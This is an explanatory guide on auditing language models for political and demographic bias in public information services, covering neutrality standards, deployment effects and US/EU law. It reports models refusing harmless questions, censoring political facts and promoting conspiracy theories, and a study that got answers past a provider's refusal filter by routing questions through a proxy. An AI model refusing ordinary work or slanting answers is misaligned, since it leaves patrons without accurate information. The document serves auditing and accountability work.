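The White House has required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors since July 2025, but there is no agreed test of neutrality. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, because groups disagree about what is neutral and what is biased. It proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality. The main candidates for a standard are treating the sides equally, following the evidence, matching public opinion, and declining to take a position.

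Paired prompts and Poli-Bias both use equal treatment as their standard. Anthropic wants a model to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise, so that users can make up their own minds. This standard suits a public library, which serves people of every party, and the auditor does not have to decide who is right. The strongest objection is false balance. If the evidence for one claim is much weaker, a model can make the two cases equally convincing only by overstating the weaker one or understating the stronger one. Anthropic's rubric covers accuracy in explanations and analysis, but evidence and persuasiveness in argumentative tasks. A model could lose points on those tasks for honestly presenting less evidence for one side.

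Someone must also decide which sides deserve equal treatment. Anthropic's pairs mainly reflect American debates, and a Dutch parliament with 15 parties has no obvious pair of opposites. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* describes the company's training as an adjustment to current political demands in the United States. If those demands change, the list of views that a model has to treat equally may change too.

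Fidelity to the evidence avoids false balance. A patron who asks whether a vaccine causes a disease should get the best-supported answer, even if one party dislikes it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a related approach. The company wrote reference answers to illustrate its own standard of objectivity and used them to develop its scoring rules. But evidence cannot settle disputes about values. Economists can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and how much it would raise pay, but not how many lost jobs the higher pay would justify. On such questions, whoever writes the reference answer has to make a political choice or avoid one by returning to equal treatment.

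The two standards conflict in the Qwen results from Poli-Bias. A model that says a described attack never happened may be correct, and a user would normally want to know that. But if it corrects only one of the two versions, it still treats the countries unequally. Abboud and colleagues count this as a disparity but also report scores without it, so readers can apply either standard.

One democratic way to decide which positions a model should take is to follow public opinion. In the simplest version, the model's positions would match those of voters, which auditors could perhaps check by comparing its votes on motions with the parties' shares of seats. The strongest objection is that majorities can be wrong about facts and unfair to minorities, and a model that repeats their views would reinforce both faults. It is also unclear which public should count when a service has users in several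 countries.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines the neutral answer to a dispute about values as the one that opposing groups approve of equally and as much as possible. Suppose 80% of the left and 40% of the right approve of answer X, 60% of each approve of Y, and 50% of each approve of Z. Y is the neutral answer, because approval of X is unbalanced and fewer people in each group approve of Z. This definition protects a minority group better than majority rule does, provided the auditor counts it as a group. But people may approve of an answer because it leaves out something uncomfortable. If 65% of each group approved of a vaguer answer, it would replace Y even if it gave patrons less information.

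Declining to take a position makes sense when a patron asks how to vote, but as a general rule it fails the people who most need the service. A patron who gets no answer about two parties' pension plans has to rely on whatever else she finds, which is easier for people with more education or time. Someone also has to decide which subjects are political enough to avoid. A library that declined every question about climate change would be treating a scientific finding as a matter of party opinion.

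A library could apply a different standard to each kind of question, checking that the model follows the evidence when a patron asks what a law does, treats each side equally when she asks for the arguments, and declines to answer when she asks whom to vote for. Questions such as whether immigration raises rents are harder to classify, because people disagree even about how far the evidence settles them. Before the audit, staff could ask patrons with different political views which standard fits each of these questions, and report separately the ones on which the patrons cannot agree.

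## Whether results for a released model hold for the deployed service

An audit tests one copy of a model under one set of conditions, and the public may use a different copy under other conditions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) found that even the route by which a question reaches the model can change the result. Spörer put 2,967 questions about 495 company annual reports to twenty models. For each question, a search program picked five passages, and every model received the same ones. The questions were about facts such as a company's revenue or legal form, so there was no obvious reason for a model to decline them.

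The eight models from Chinese providers received 23,736 requests in all. The final data contain 18 refusals, 15 from three DeepSeek models and three from GLM 5. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. GLM 5's three refusals were about Ralph Lauren, an American clothing company whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The sensitive words were in the retrieved passages, not the questions, so a library patron could get an error message in reply to a harmless question because of a document that the library's search program supplied.

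Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2.6 refused 20 more questions, six of them about the video game company Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Spörer resent these 20 questions through a proxy, an outside company that relays requests to Moonshot, and Kimi answered them all. The published data include those answers, so the 18 refusals exclude these 20. Moonshot's own service handled at least 2,613 of the questions and refused up to 0.8% of them, about ten times the overall rate of 0.08%. The other three Chinese models never refused, but Spörer reached them only through proxies, so their developers' own services might still refuse some of the questions.

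The study used only hosted services, and DeepSeek's refusals came from a filter that a local copy would lack. But the weights can also contain restrictions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the downloadable version of Qwen3-8B censored its responses to 74% of a set of adversarial prompts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. An institution should therefore audit the same deployment that its patrons will use.

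### Further training

The weights may change before they reach a library's server. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compares base models with the versions trained to follow instructions. This training generally raised the models' expertise scores but left demographic groups in much the same order. It also widened the differences in reading level by age and education.

An institution may then train the model on its own texts. Training on Harris and colleagues' slanted articles made Llama 3.1 8B much less even-handed, but the effect of ordinary texts is harder to predict. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), training on books made Llama 3 70B refer to Christianity and Islam less often, but made Gemini refer to both more often. A test of one retrained model is therefore weak evidence of how another will behave.

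Harmless training data can also weaken a developer's safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes in the training set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that retrained models sometimes wrote incoherent replies, which automated judges scored unreliably. Both studies measured safety, not fairness, but a fairness audit that relies on a judge model has the same weakness. Staff should read a sample of the retrained model's replies before trusting its scores.

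### Models derived from Chinese models

Because anyone can build on DeepSeek's weights, Qiu and colleagues worry that its restrictions could pass into other products without users' knowledge. Companies also use one model's answers to train another, which might pass on restrictions too. In July 2026, Albergotti reported research by the San Francisco company CTGT suggesting that models derived from DeepSeek's or Moonshot's do not always keep the original models' censorship. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed. A model that CTGT had trained on the DeepSeek model's answers responded that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

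*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by CTGT's founder, cgorlla, gives the figures. The company wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one about another country. One pair, for example, covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, two famines under communist governments. Four judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash's scores differed by 45 points between the Chinese and non-Chinese questions. Each derived model's gap was within one point of that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the American model it started from.

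This is good evidence about one common arrangement, in which a company improves an American model by training it on a Chinese model's answers about an unrelated subject. The training answers were all about finance, and none touched on subjects sensitive in China. CTGT has not yet tested a model that was Chinese to begin with.

However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that DeepSeek-R1's censorship does carry over to models trained on its answers. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, reports newer research with a similar result. Differences in the starting model and in the subjects of the training answers may explain the conflicting results. Until someone varies both in one experiment, a library can't tell how a derived model will behave from the models it came from, and has to test the derived model itself.

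### Quantisation

A library with modest hardware will often run a quantised copy of a model. Quantisation barely changed the average political scores in Debevc and colleagues' tests, but its effects on demographic bias are larger and less regular. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues compared four models with seven quantised versions of each. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the library audit. AWQ and GPTQ are two common methods of quantisation.

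| Copy of Llama 3.1 8B | Stereotype score | Income gap between men and women | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 6.1 | 63.1% |
| 8-bit, AWQ | 5.7 | 0.6 | 62.0% |
| 8-bit, GPTQ | 5.9 | 13.8 | 62.9% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 7.0 | 0.4 | 64.8% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 6.3 | 0.2 | 58.5% |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 13.0 | 9.9 | 42.6% |

The stereotype score uses questions that the accompanying text does not give enough information to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The score rises when the model guesses in line with a stereotype. The income gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model predicts a high income for men and for women. Every change from the original in these two columns is statistically significant.

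The 4-bit AWQ copy did slightly better than the original on the general-knowledge exam, but its stereotype score nearly doubled and its income gap almost disappeared. A library that checked only the exam would have missed both changes. The two 8-bit copies had similar stereotype scores but very different income gaps, so an audit has to identify the quantisation method as well as the number of bits. The income test has only 200 prompts and the researchers ran it once, so its exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

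Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantised copies of ten models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. On two multiple-choice tests, 13% to 14% of the answers changed even where the average bias score did not change significantly. The average can stay the same if as many answers become biased as stop being biased. In a test of conversations the share reached 21%, but there another model judged which replies were biased. Across the tests, answers about which the original model was very uncertain changed 10% to 20% of the time, while its confident answers usually changed less than 2% of the time.

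The average can also hide opposite effects on different groups. In the quantised copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased responses fell by 10.3% on questions about short people and rose by 7% on questions about men. Hua and colleagues' summary attributes a wider range, from −14% to +18.6%, to a single model, but their detailed results show that the extremes come from different models.

Hua and colleagues recommend 8-bit copies where possible. Average bias scores changed significantly in about 2% of cases with 8-bit copies and in 9% to 13% with 4-bit copies. The advice is useful, but they tested only one 8-bit method, and both 8-bit copies of Llama in the table have higher stereotype scores than the original.

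The two studies also disagree about whether quantisation makes bias worse. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that it tends to increase stereotyping and unfairness, whereas Hua and colleagues found that bias was as likely to fall as to rise. The results may differ partly because of how the studies determined the model's answers. For multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues took the option the model gave the highest probability. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that the harm appeared mainly in the text the model wrote, and much less in its probabilities. A library should test the written text, because that is what patrons read.

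### The system prompt and the documents

The deployer adds a system prompt that the developer never tested, and this prompt might include an instruction to treat everyone fairly. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India, found that such an instruction usually reduced demographic differences but increased them for some models. GLM 5.1 became more biased even in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, where the instruction made no other model more biased. A library that adds such an instruction should therefore run the audit with and without it.

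Retrieved documents can add bias to a model's answers. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) tested 16 models with documents containing stereotypes about gender, age, race or religion. The answers became significantly more biased, even for models that had shown little bias on their own. Attempts to correct the bias through the prompt worked less well when the prompt also contained such documents.

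Those documents were chosen because they contain stereotypes, and a library's own pages should contain fewer. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) tested for more than 13 types of bias using longer, more realistic documents, and found that outside documents can reduce bias. It also cites earlier work in which fairness declined even after researchers removed biased material from the collection. For small models, *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) proposes a filter that discards biased documents after the search.

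The search program is often a model too, and someone may have retrained it. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) measured gender bias across 28 professions in a search model retrained for job recommendations. The bias score changed by −0.012, but the 95% interval, from −0.028 to 0.002, includes zero, so retraining may not have affected bias.

In an information service, the search program probably does more harm by missing the right page than by finding a prejudiced one. Spörer's twenty models answered 77.9% of questions correctly when the passages contained enough information, and 12.0% when they did not. Suppose that the search program finds the right page for 95% of questions in standard English and 85% of those in a learner's English. With Spörer's two accuracy rates, the first group gets

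0.95 × 77.9% + 0.05 × 12.0% = 74.6%

correct answers, and the second gets 68.0%. The gap is 6.6 points, although the model treats both groups identically once it has the passages. An audit of the weights alone would find no gap at all.

### Changes after the audit

A service can also change after it has passed an audit. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system for detecting such changes. About every two weeks, it prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and counts the refusals. The text never changes, so a different result must come from the service or from chance.

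Without any announcement from OpenAI, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, and GPT-5's rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20% in the week of 2 September.

Each topic has only about ten pages, so a change in a few pages can shift these percentages a lot. The rise for abortion came from two pages. If the rise for Israel came from four pages, and none changed the other way, chance would produce a shift that one-sided about one time in eight. AI Watchman tracks 52 categories, so some jumps are bound to occur by chance.

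Dai and colleagues therefore sent several of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. At that refusal rate, a single request would still be answered one time in four. The reruns show that GPT-4.1 was consistently refusing some of these pages by then, but not exactly how much had changed, because nobody had sent the pages 100 times before the rise.

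DeepSeek's refusals were much more consistent. Over the same period, it switched between refusing and answering on seven pages in English and three in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. But a service can refuse consistently and still change its model. During AI Watchman's tests in summer 2025, the name "deepseek-chat" pointed to a version of DeepSeek-V3 from March. Spörer later used the same name to run what the study reports as V3.1 and V3.2. The two runs gave different answers to 1,527 of the 2,967 questions, though some of those differences may be random. It is not possible to confirm from the provider's logs which version produced the answers.

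A deliberate upgrade can replace one fault with another. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, newer Qwen models refuse fewer questions on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive but slant their answers more.

### What an auditor can do with the weights

An institution that holds the weights can check that the model it audited is the one in service. It computes a checksum for each copy, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and compares the two. It can also fix the software, hardware and random seed so that a second run gives the same or very nearly the same replies. Spörer could not do this for Kimi K2.6, because the model rejected the setting that turns off random word choice.

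An auditor with access to the weights can also find where a disparity arises. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1. Filters in the official app interrupt or overwrite some political answers, while other restrictions are in the model itself, and outsiders can tell the two apart only because the weights are available. A library's auditor could put the same questions to the model alone, then add the system prompt, then add the documents, and finally test the public service. If a disparity first appears when the documents are added, retraining the model is probably the wrong fix.

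An auditor can also test whether the model internally represents a user's traits, such as race or education. As a model processes a message, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. The auditor trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a trait from these numbers, and then checks whether the probe can tell one group's messages from another's. Tonneau and colleagues instead asked the model to state its prediction about the user.

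A probe can show that the information is there, but not that it affects the reply. It can also fail when few messages contain any demographic evidence, as Hai and Li showed. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) uses hidden states in another way, to check what further training has done. Its measure is

ΔB = B(retrained model) − B(original model),

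where B is higher when the hidden states place a group closer to positive attributes than to negative ones. A negative ΔB means that the group has moved towards the negative attributes. Hua and colleagues note that earlier research found only a weak relationship between internal measures and bias in a model's actual work. A library could use ΔB as a quick warning after retraining, but it would still have to test the replies.

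Auditors without the weights have to send every question through the service, which can be slow and expensive. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer questions because it chooses those that should narrow the remaining uncertainty most. In a test on hate speech detection, the method needed an average of 144 queries to estimate a gap between groups to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling. The reduction was smaller in a test on biographies (340 queries against 1,748), and smaller still in that test when an error of 0.05 was acceptable (148 against 212). The method also needs questions with known answers and a numerical score for each reply, so it would suit a test of scam detection better than one of open-ended advice.

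### A record that lets others repeat the test

Developers' documents are a starting point for a record of the audit. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card stating that its results apply "only to this specific release" and that anyone who retrains the model must evaluate it again. The library must then add everything that it or its host has changed. Spörer's appendix is a good example of how to do this. It lists the route and exact identifier for each model, marks names that do not point to a fixed version, and describes the search program and the judge. It leaves out the temperature, which each provider set to its own default.

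A minimal record for an information service would contain the following.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Exact name and version, checksum, and any further training |
| Quantisation | Method, number of bits, and who made the copy |
| Host and route | Who ran the model, through which service, and with which filters |
| Instructions | The full system prompt and the template that formats messages |
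| Documents | A dated copy of the collection, the search program, and how many passages it sends |
| Settings | Software, hardware, temperature, random seed and maximum length of reply |
| Questions | The full text of every version, the dates, and the number of repeats |
| Scoring | The rules, the correct answers and their sources, and the judge model's version and instructions |
| Replies | Every reply, including refusals, error messages and second attempts |

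Second attempts can hide a finding if the first ones aren't recorded. If Spörer had kept only Kimi's final answers and not described the first 20 refusals, nobody could have learned from the data that Moonshot's filter existed. If a host will not disclose its filters or model version, the library should record "unknown". The library should also write its own test questions so that it can publish the whole record without exposing patrons' questions.

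## What United States and European Union law asks of deployers

Whether an institution has to run a fairness audit depends on where it is, how it obtained the model and what it uses the model for. In the United States, the federal rules on political neutrality apply to federal agencies, while county and university libraries mainly have to consider civil rights law. The European Union's AI Act covers both public and private institutions, but it places few duties on those whose chatbots only give information.

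### Executive Order 14319

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

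The word "intentionally" limits what an audit can prove. If the left-wing lean that Debevc and colleagues measured in larger open-weight models was an unplanned result of the training texts, the developers may not have broken the rule. A viewpoint disparity could still violate the truth-seeking principle, for example if a model leaves out established facts about one government.

The administration argues that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope and the American Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. A third objected to "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The second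 example is the most persuasive because the model in effect failed a counterfactual test. But the first two examples concern images, and the binding rules cover only language models. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that agencies need to apply the later guidance to image generators only "where practicable".

The order covers executive departments, military departments, independent agencies of the executive branch and government-owned corporations. It applies to the National Agricultural Library, which is part of the Department of Agriculture, but not to a county library or a state university. It gives nobody a right to sue, so a patron who finds a federal chatbot partisan can complain but cannot enforce the order in court.

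### What agencies must request from vendors

The White House budget office issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires agencies to request four things from anyone who sells them a language model.

| Item | Typical contents | Use in a fairness audit |
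|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Uses the developer allows and forbids | Little |
| Model, system or data card | Summary of training, known risks and benchmark scores | Useful if the developer tested for bias and published the results |
| Resources for users | Tutorials and guides | Little |
| Feedback channel | An inbox or contact for reporting answers that violate the principles | Reveals some faults after launch |

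An agency can pass this stage without seeing any bias tests. It may also request the system prompt, the content filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. A footnote suggests that models serving the public may need additional documentation. An agency can also ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to satisfy another government's rules, which would include both Chinese censorship requirements and the AI Act.

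The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The new policies must include a way for agency users to report answers that violate the principles. The memorandum does not require a separate way for the public to report answers to the agency, although members of the public might be able to use the vendor's feedback address.

New contracts must include terms on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should amend existing contracts before extending them. If a vendor fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time and the agency ends the contract, the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It does not set a minimum score and, as Crowell & Moring point out, does not ban any particular model.

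### The footnote on open-source models

The sixth footnote of M-26-04 exempts models "acquired pursuant to a free, open-source license", which include many open-weight models, from the memorandum's requirements. Before using such models, agencies "should establish procedures to perform due diligence" on whether they follow the two principles. The footnote does not specify a test, a sample size or a record that agencies must keep.

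The exemption does not cover every open-weight model, because some do not have an open-source licence. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Ministral 8B, the three models in the library audit, all came with their developers' own licences, which restrict some uses. On a strict reading, none of them qualifies. However, the memorandum's main duties concern solicitations, orders and contracts, and an agency that downloads a model for free may have none of these, so it is unclear what the agency would have to do.

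An agency's obligations also depend on how it gets the model. An agency that downloads a model with an open-source licence and runs it on its own server can rely on the footnote. If it instead pays a contractor to host the same weights, it is buying a service that contains a language model, so it probably has to request the four items and add the contract terms. It may also ask about any filters, instructions or further training the contractor added.

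An agency without a vendor has to find the evidence itself. It can start with the developer's published documentation and other people's audits, but these rarely cover the model as the agency will run it, with its own quantisation, system prompt and documents. The memorandum's appendix offers a partial template. It advises an agency that develops its own model to record how it trained and evaluated the model, what controls the model has and how the agency uses feedback. An agency that downloads a model can record all of this except the original training, which it can describe only if the developer has published the details, as the developers of Apertus did.

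The missing information matters most for Chinese models, several of which have open-source licences but refuse some political questions or leave out political facts. A vendor of such a model might have to explain what its developer changed to comply with Chinese law. An agency that downloads the model itself has nobody to ask, so it should test the model with its own list of essential facts, in each language its users write in.

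An agency that does its own testing does not depend on a seller's account of the product. But the staff who chose the model have a reason to approve it, and there is no vendor to repair a fault or pay for the model's removal.

### How the Energy Department applied the rules

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, turns the principles into contract terms. Before the department invites bids for an AI system, staff must assess its likely impact, including its effects on civil rights and the need for bias tests. The contractor must then run tests designed to detect "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using government-approved sets of questions. It must check compliance at least once a year, unless the government sets another schedule, and correct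 material bias at its own expense. If it does not, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system.

The department's clause goes further than the executive order, which forbids developers to encode political judgements intentionally. The clause forbids a system to favour any party or viewpoint systematically by default, whatever the cause. Its testing duty covers demographic disparities as well as political ones, so an agency can audit for both within the administration's policy.

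The clause does not define how large a difference must be to count as systematic. That gives contractors an incentive to run small tests, which are less likely to detect one. Detecting a small gap in accuracy can take thousands of answers per group, so the department should approve the number of questions as well as their content.

The letter does not repeat the open-source exemption, but it works mainly through contracts, so little of it can be enforced against the developer of a model that is free to download. For now, it also excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

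A stricter rule may follow for purchases through the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. Its draft clause of March 2026 asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the principles. According to Jenner & Block, a law firm, the June version dropped the reference to efforts, so contractors would have to ensure it. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain that the duties also reach developers and operators with no direct government contract, and Jenner & Block add that some of these companies may not know they are supporting one. The developer of a freely downloaded model could easily be in that position, and the contractor would then have to vouch for training it never saw. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when a trade group submitted *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026).

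### Vendors that assess themselves

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim of neutral AI but argues that M-26-04 lets vendors judge their own products. An earlier memorandum on buying AI required independent evaluation, but M-26-04 does not mention it for language models. Vendors can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks, and complaints usually go to the vendor, which has the most reason to dismiss them. Most leading developers already had federal contracts when the rules appeared. Hickok's main example is xAI's Grok, which agencies kept using after it promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the Holocaust's death toll. Hickok's organisation was among those that had asked the budget office to act on Grok.

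The administration's order tells the budget office to avoid excessive detail and let vendors comply in different ways, which makes sense when experts do not agree on a test of neutrality. But the government can allow different methods without letting vendors grade their own results. The Energy Department's clause partly addresses this by having the government approve the questions, but the contractor still runs the tests and normally reports only a summary. With an open-weight model, the agency or an outside auditor could check the contractor's figures by rerunning the same questions on the same weights.

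### Unintended disparities and federal funding

A county library that receives federal money must comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin. The law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy unintentionally harms one group more than another. *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (Justice Department, 2025) removed liability for disparate impact from the department's regulations on 10 December 2025. Ogletree Deakins' *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability From Title VI Enforcement Regulations* lists state and local agencies, schools and nonprofit organisations among the affected recipients of federal money.

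The change makes little difference to patrons who want to sue. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* explains that private plaintiffs have had to prove intentional discrimination since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*. The new rule requires the Justice Department to prove it too. Other agencies have their own Title VI regulations, but Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directs all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The order also directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws against disparate impact. A library may still have duties under those state laws.

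An audit might find that a library's search program returns the right page less often for questions in a learner's English. The library applies the same software to everyone and does not intend the gap, so this is a typical disparate impact, which the Justice Department no longer treats as a violation of Title VI. A model that gives worse answers when only the surname changes is harder to classify. Because it responds to a sign of race or national origin, its behavior resembles different treatment more than a neutral rule does. But the library did not choose that behavior, and a plaintiff would still have to show intent.

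Particle.news' *Justice Department Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Effective Immediately* reports that statistical disparities can still help to prove intent. A library whose audit found a large gap would therefore be in a weaker legal position if it recorded the gap and did nothing than if it corrected it. A library that does not test could go on giving some patrons worse answers without knowing it, though a cautious lawyer might advise against testing to avoid creating such evidence.

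Federal advice on this point is also inconsistent. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the Attorney General recommended in July 2025 that funding recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Five months later, the Justice Department stopped treating such an impact as a violation in itself.

### Is an information chatbot high-risk in the EU?

The AI Act reserves its most demanding rules for "high-risk" systems. Developers of these systems must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent and correct them. Apart from products such as machinery and medical devices, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on a fixed list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that having a person supervise a listed system does not stop it from being high-risk.

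A chatbot that explains how to upload a résumé or when a tax form is due has no listed purpose, so it is not high-risk. Two listed purposes could affect a public information service, and one is evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits. A chatbot that states the general income limit for housing support probably does not do this, but one that collects a person's income and family details probably does if a public authority uses its result to decide the claim. The draft guidelines treat linked components as one system when together they influence an individual decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by separating the chatbot from the software that calculates eligibility.

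The other item, described in European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, covers systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. A library chatbot that accidentally favours one party is not intended for that purpose, so the Act does not require the library to test for the lean, even if it affects some patrons' votes.

Even high-risk systems do not yet have to meet these rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list. A system in use before that date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

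### When a library becomes a provider

The Act places most duties on the "provider" and fewer on the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, whether or not users pay. "Putting into service" includes first use by the organisation that built the system.

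A library that downloads a model, adds a system prompt and documents, and opens "Ask the City Library" to the public therefore probably becomes the provider of that system as well as its deployer, even if it doesn't change the model's weights. The developer of the weights remains the provider of the model, which the Act regulates separately. If a contractor builds the chatbot and the library puts its own name on it, the library may still be the provider, because it had the system developed.

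Becoming the provider of the model is much harder. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of text it processes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a library would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach that threshold. Training it three times on 1,000 library guides of 2,000 tokens each would use 6 million tokens, about a millionth of the threshold. System prompts and retrieved documents involve no training, and quantisation involves little or none.

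An institution can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. If it buys an ordinary chatbot and starts using it to decide benefit claims, it takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The institution should check for such a clause before changing the purpose.

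### What the open-source exemption leaves in place

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties, as chatbots are. The exemption also depends on the licence of the whole system, so a library's chatbot does not qualify just because the model inside it is open source.

The Act has a separate exemption for general-purpose models, except those powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. A developer that releases a model under a genuinely open licence, and publishes its weights and basic information about its design and use, does not have to prepare the technical documents that companies building on a closed model can expect. As with the gap in M-26-04, an institution that downloads the model has to gather much of the evidence itself.

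The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 text exempts free open-source tools, but not general-purpose models, from this duty. It is hard to see how the rule will work for a library that has downloaded a model without contacting its developer.

### What users must be told

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes an exception where the use of AI is obvious from the circumstances. A library should not rely on the exception, since someone who used to email a librarian may assume a person is still answering. Providers must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August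 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Deployers must also disclose when text they publish on matters of public interest is AI-generated and no person has reviewed it, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. A library that posts a model's summary of a referendum on its website without checking it must therefore label the summary as AI-generated. A private reply to one patron probably does not count as publication under this rule, but the patron must still know that a machine wrote it.

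The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that its guidelines on these duties will apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, while the duties already apply. None of these duties requires a library to warn patrons about measured bias. The Act also requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendments make clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

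### Using sensitive data to test for bias

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and political opinions. An auditor who wants to know whether patrons from an ethnic minority get worse answers may need this information. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. Article 4a, added in July 2026, extends the permission to deployers and to other systems, including ordinary chatbots. It states that the permission "does not create any obligation" to test for bias.

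The permission applies only if the bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, so a difference in how often patrons are greeted with "Dear" would hardly qualify. Using the data must also be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymous data must be inadequate for the purpose. A library should therefore begin with invented patrons, as Wang and colleagues did. If it then has reason to think that invented messages don't reflect how its patrons write, it has a better case for using real ones.

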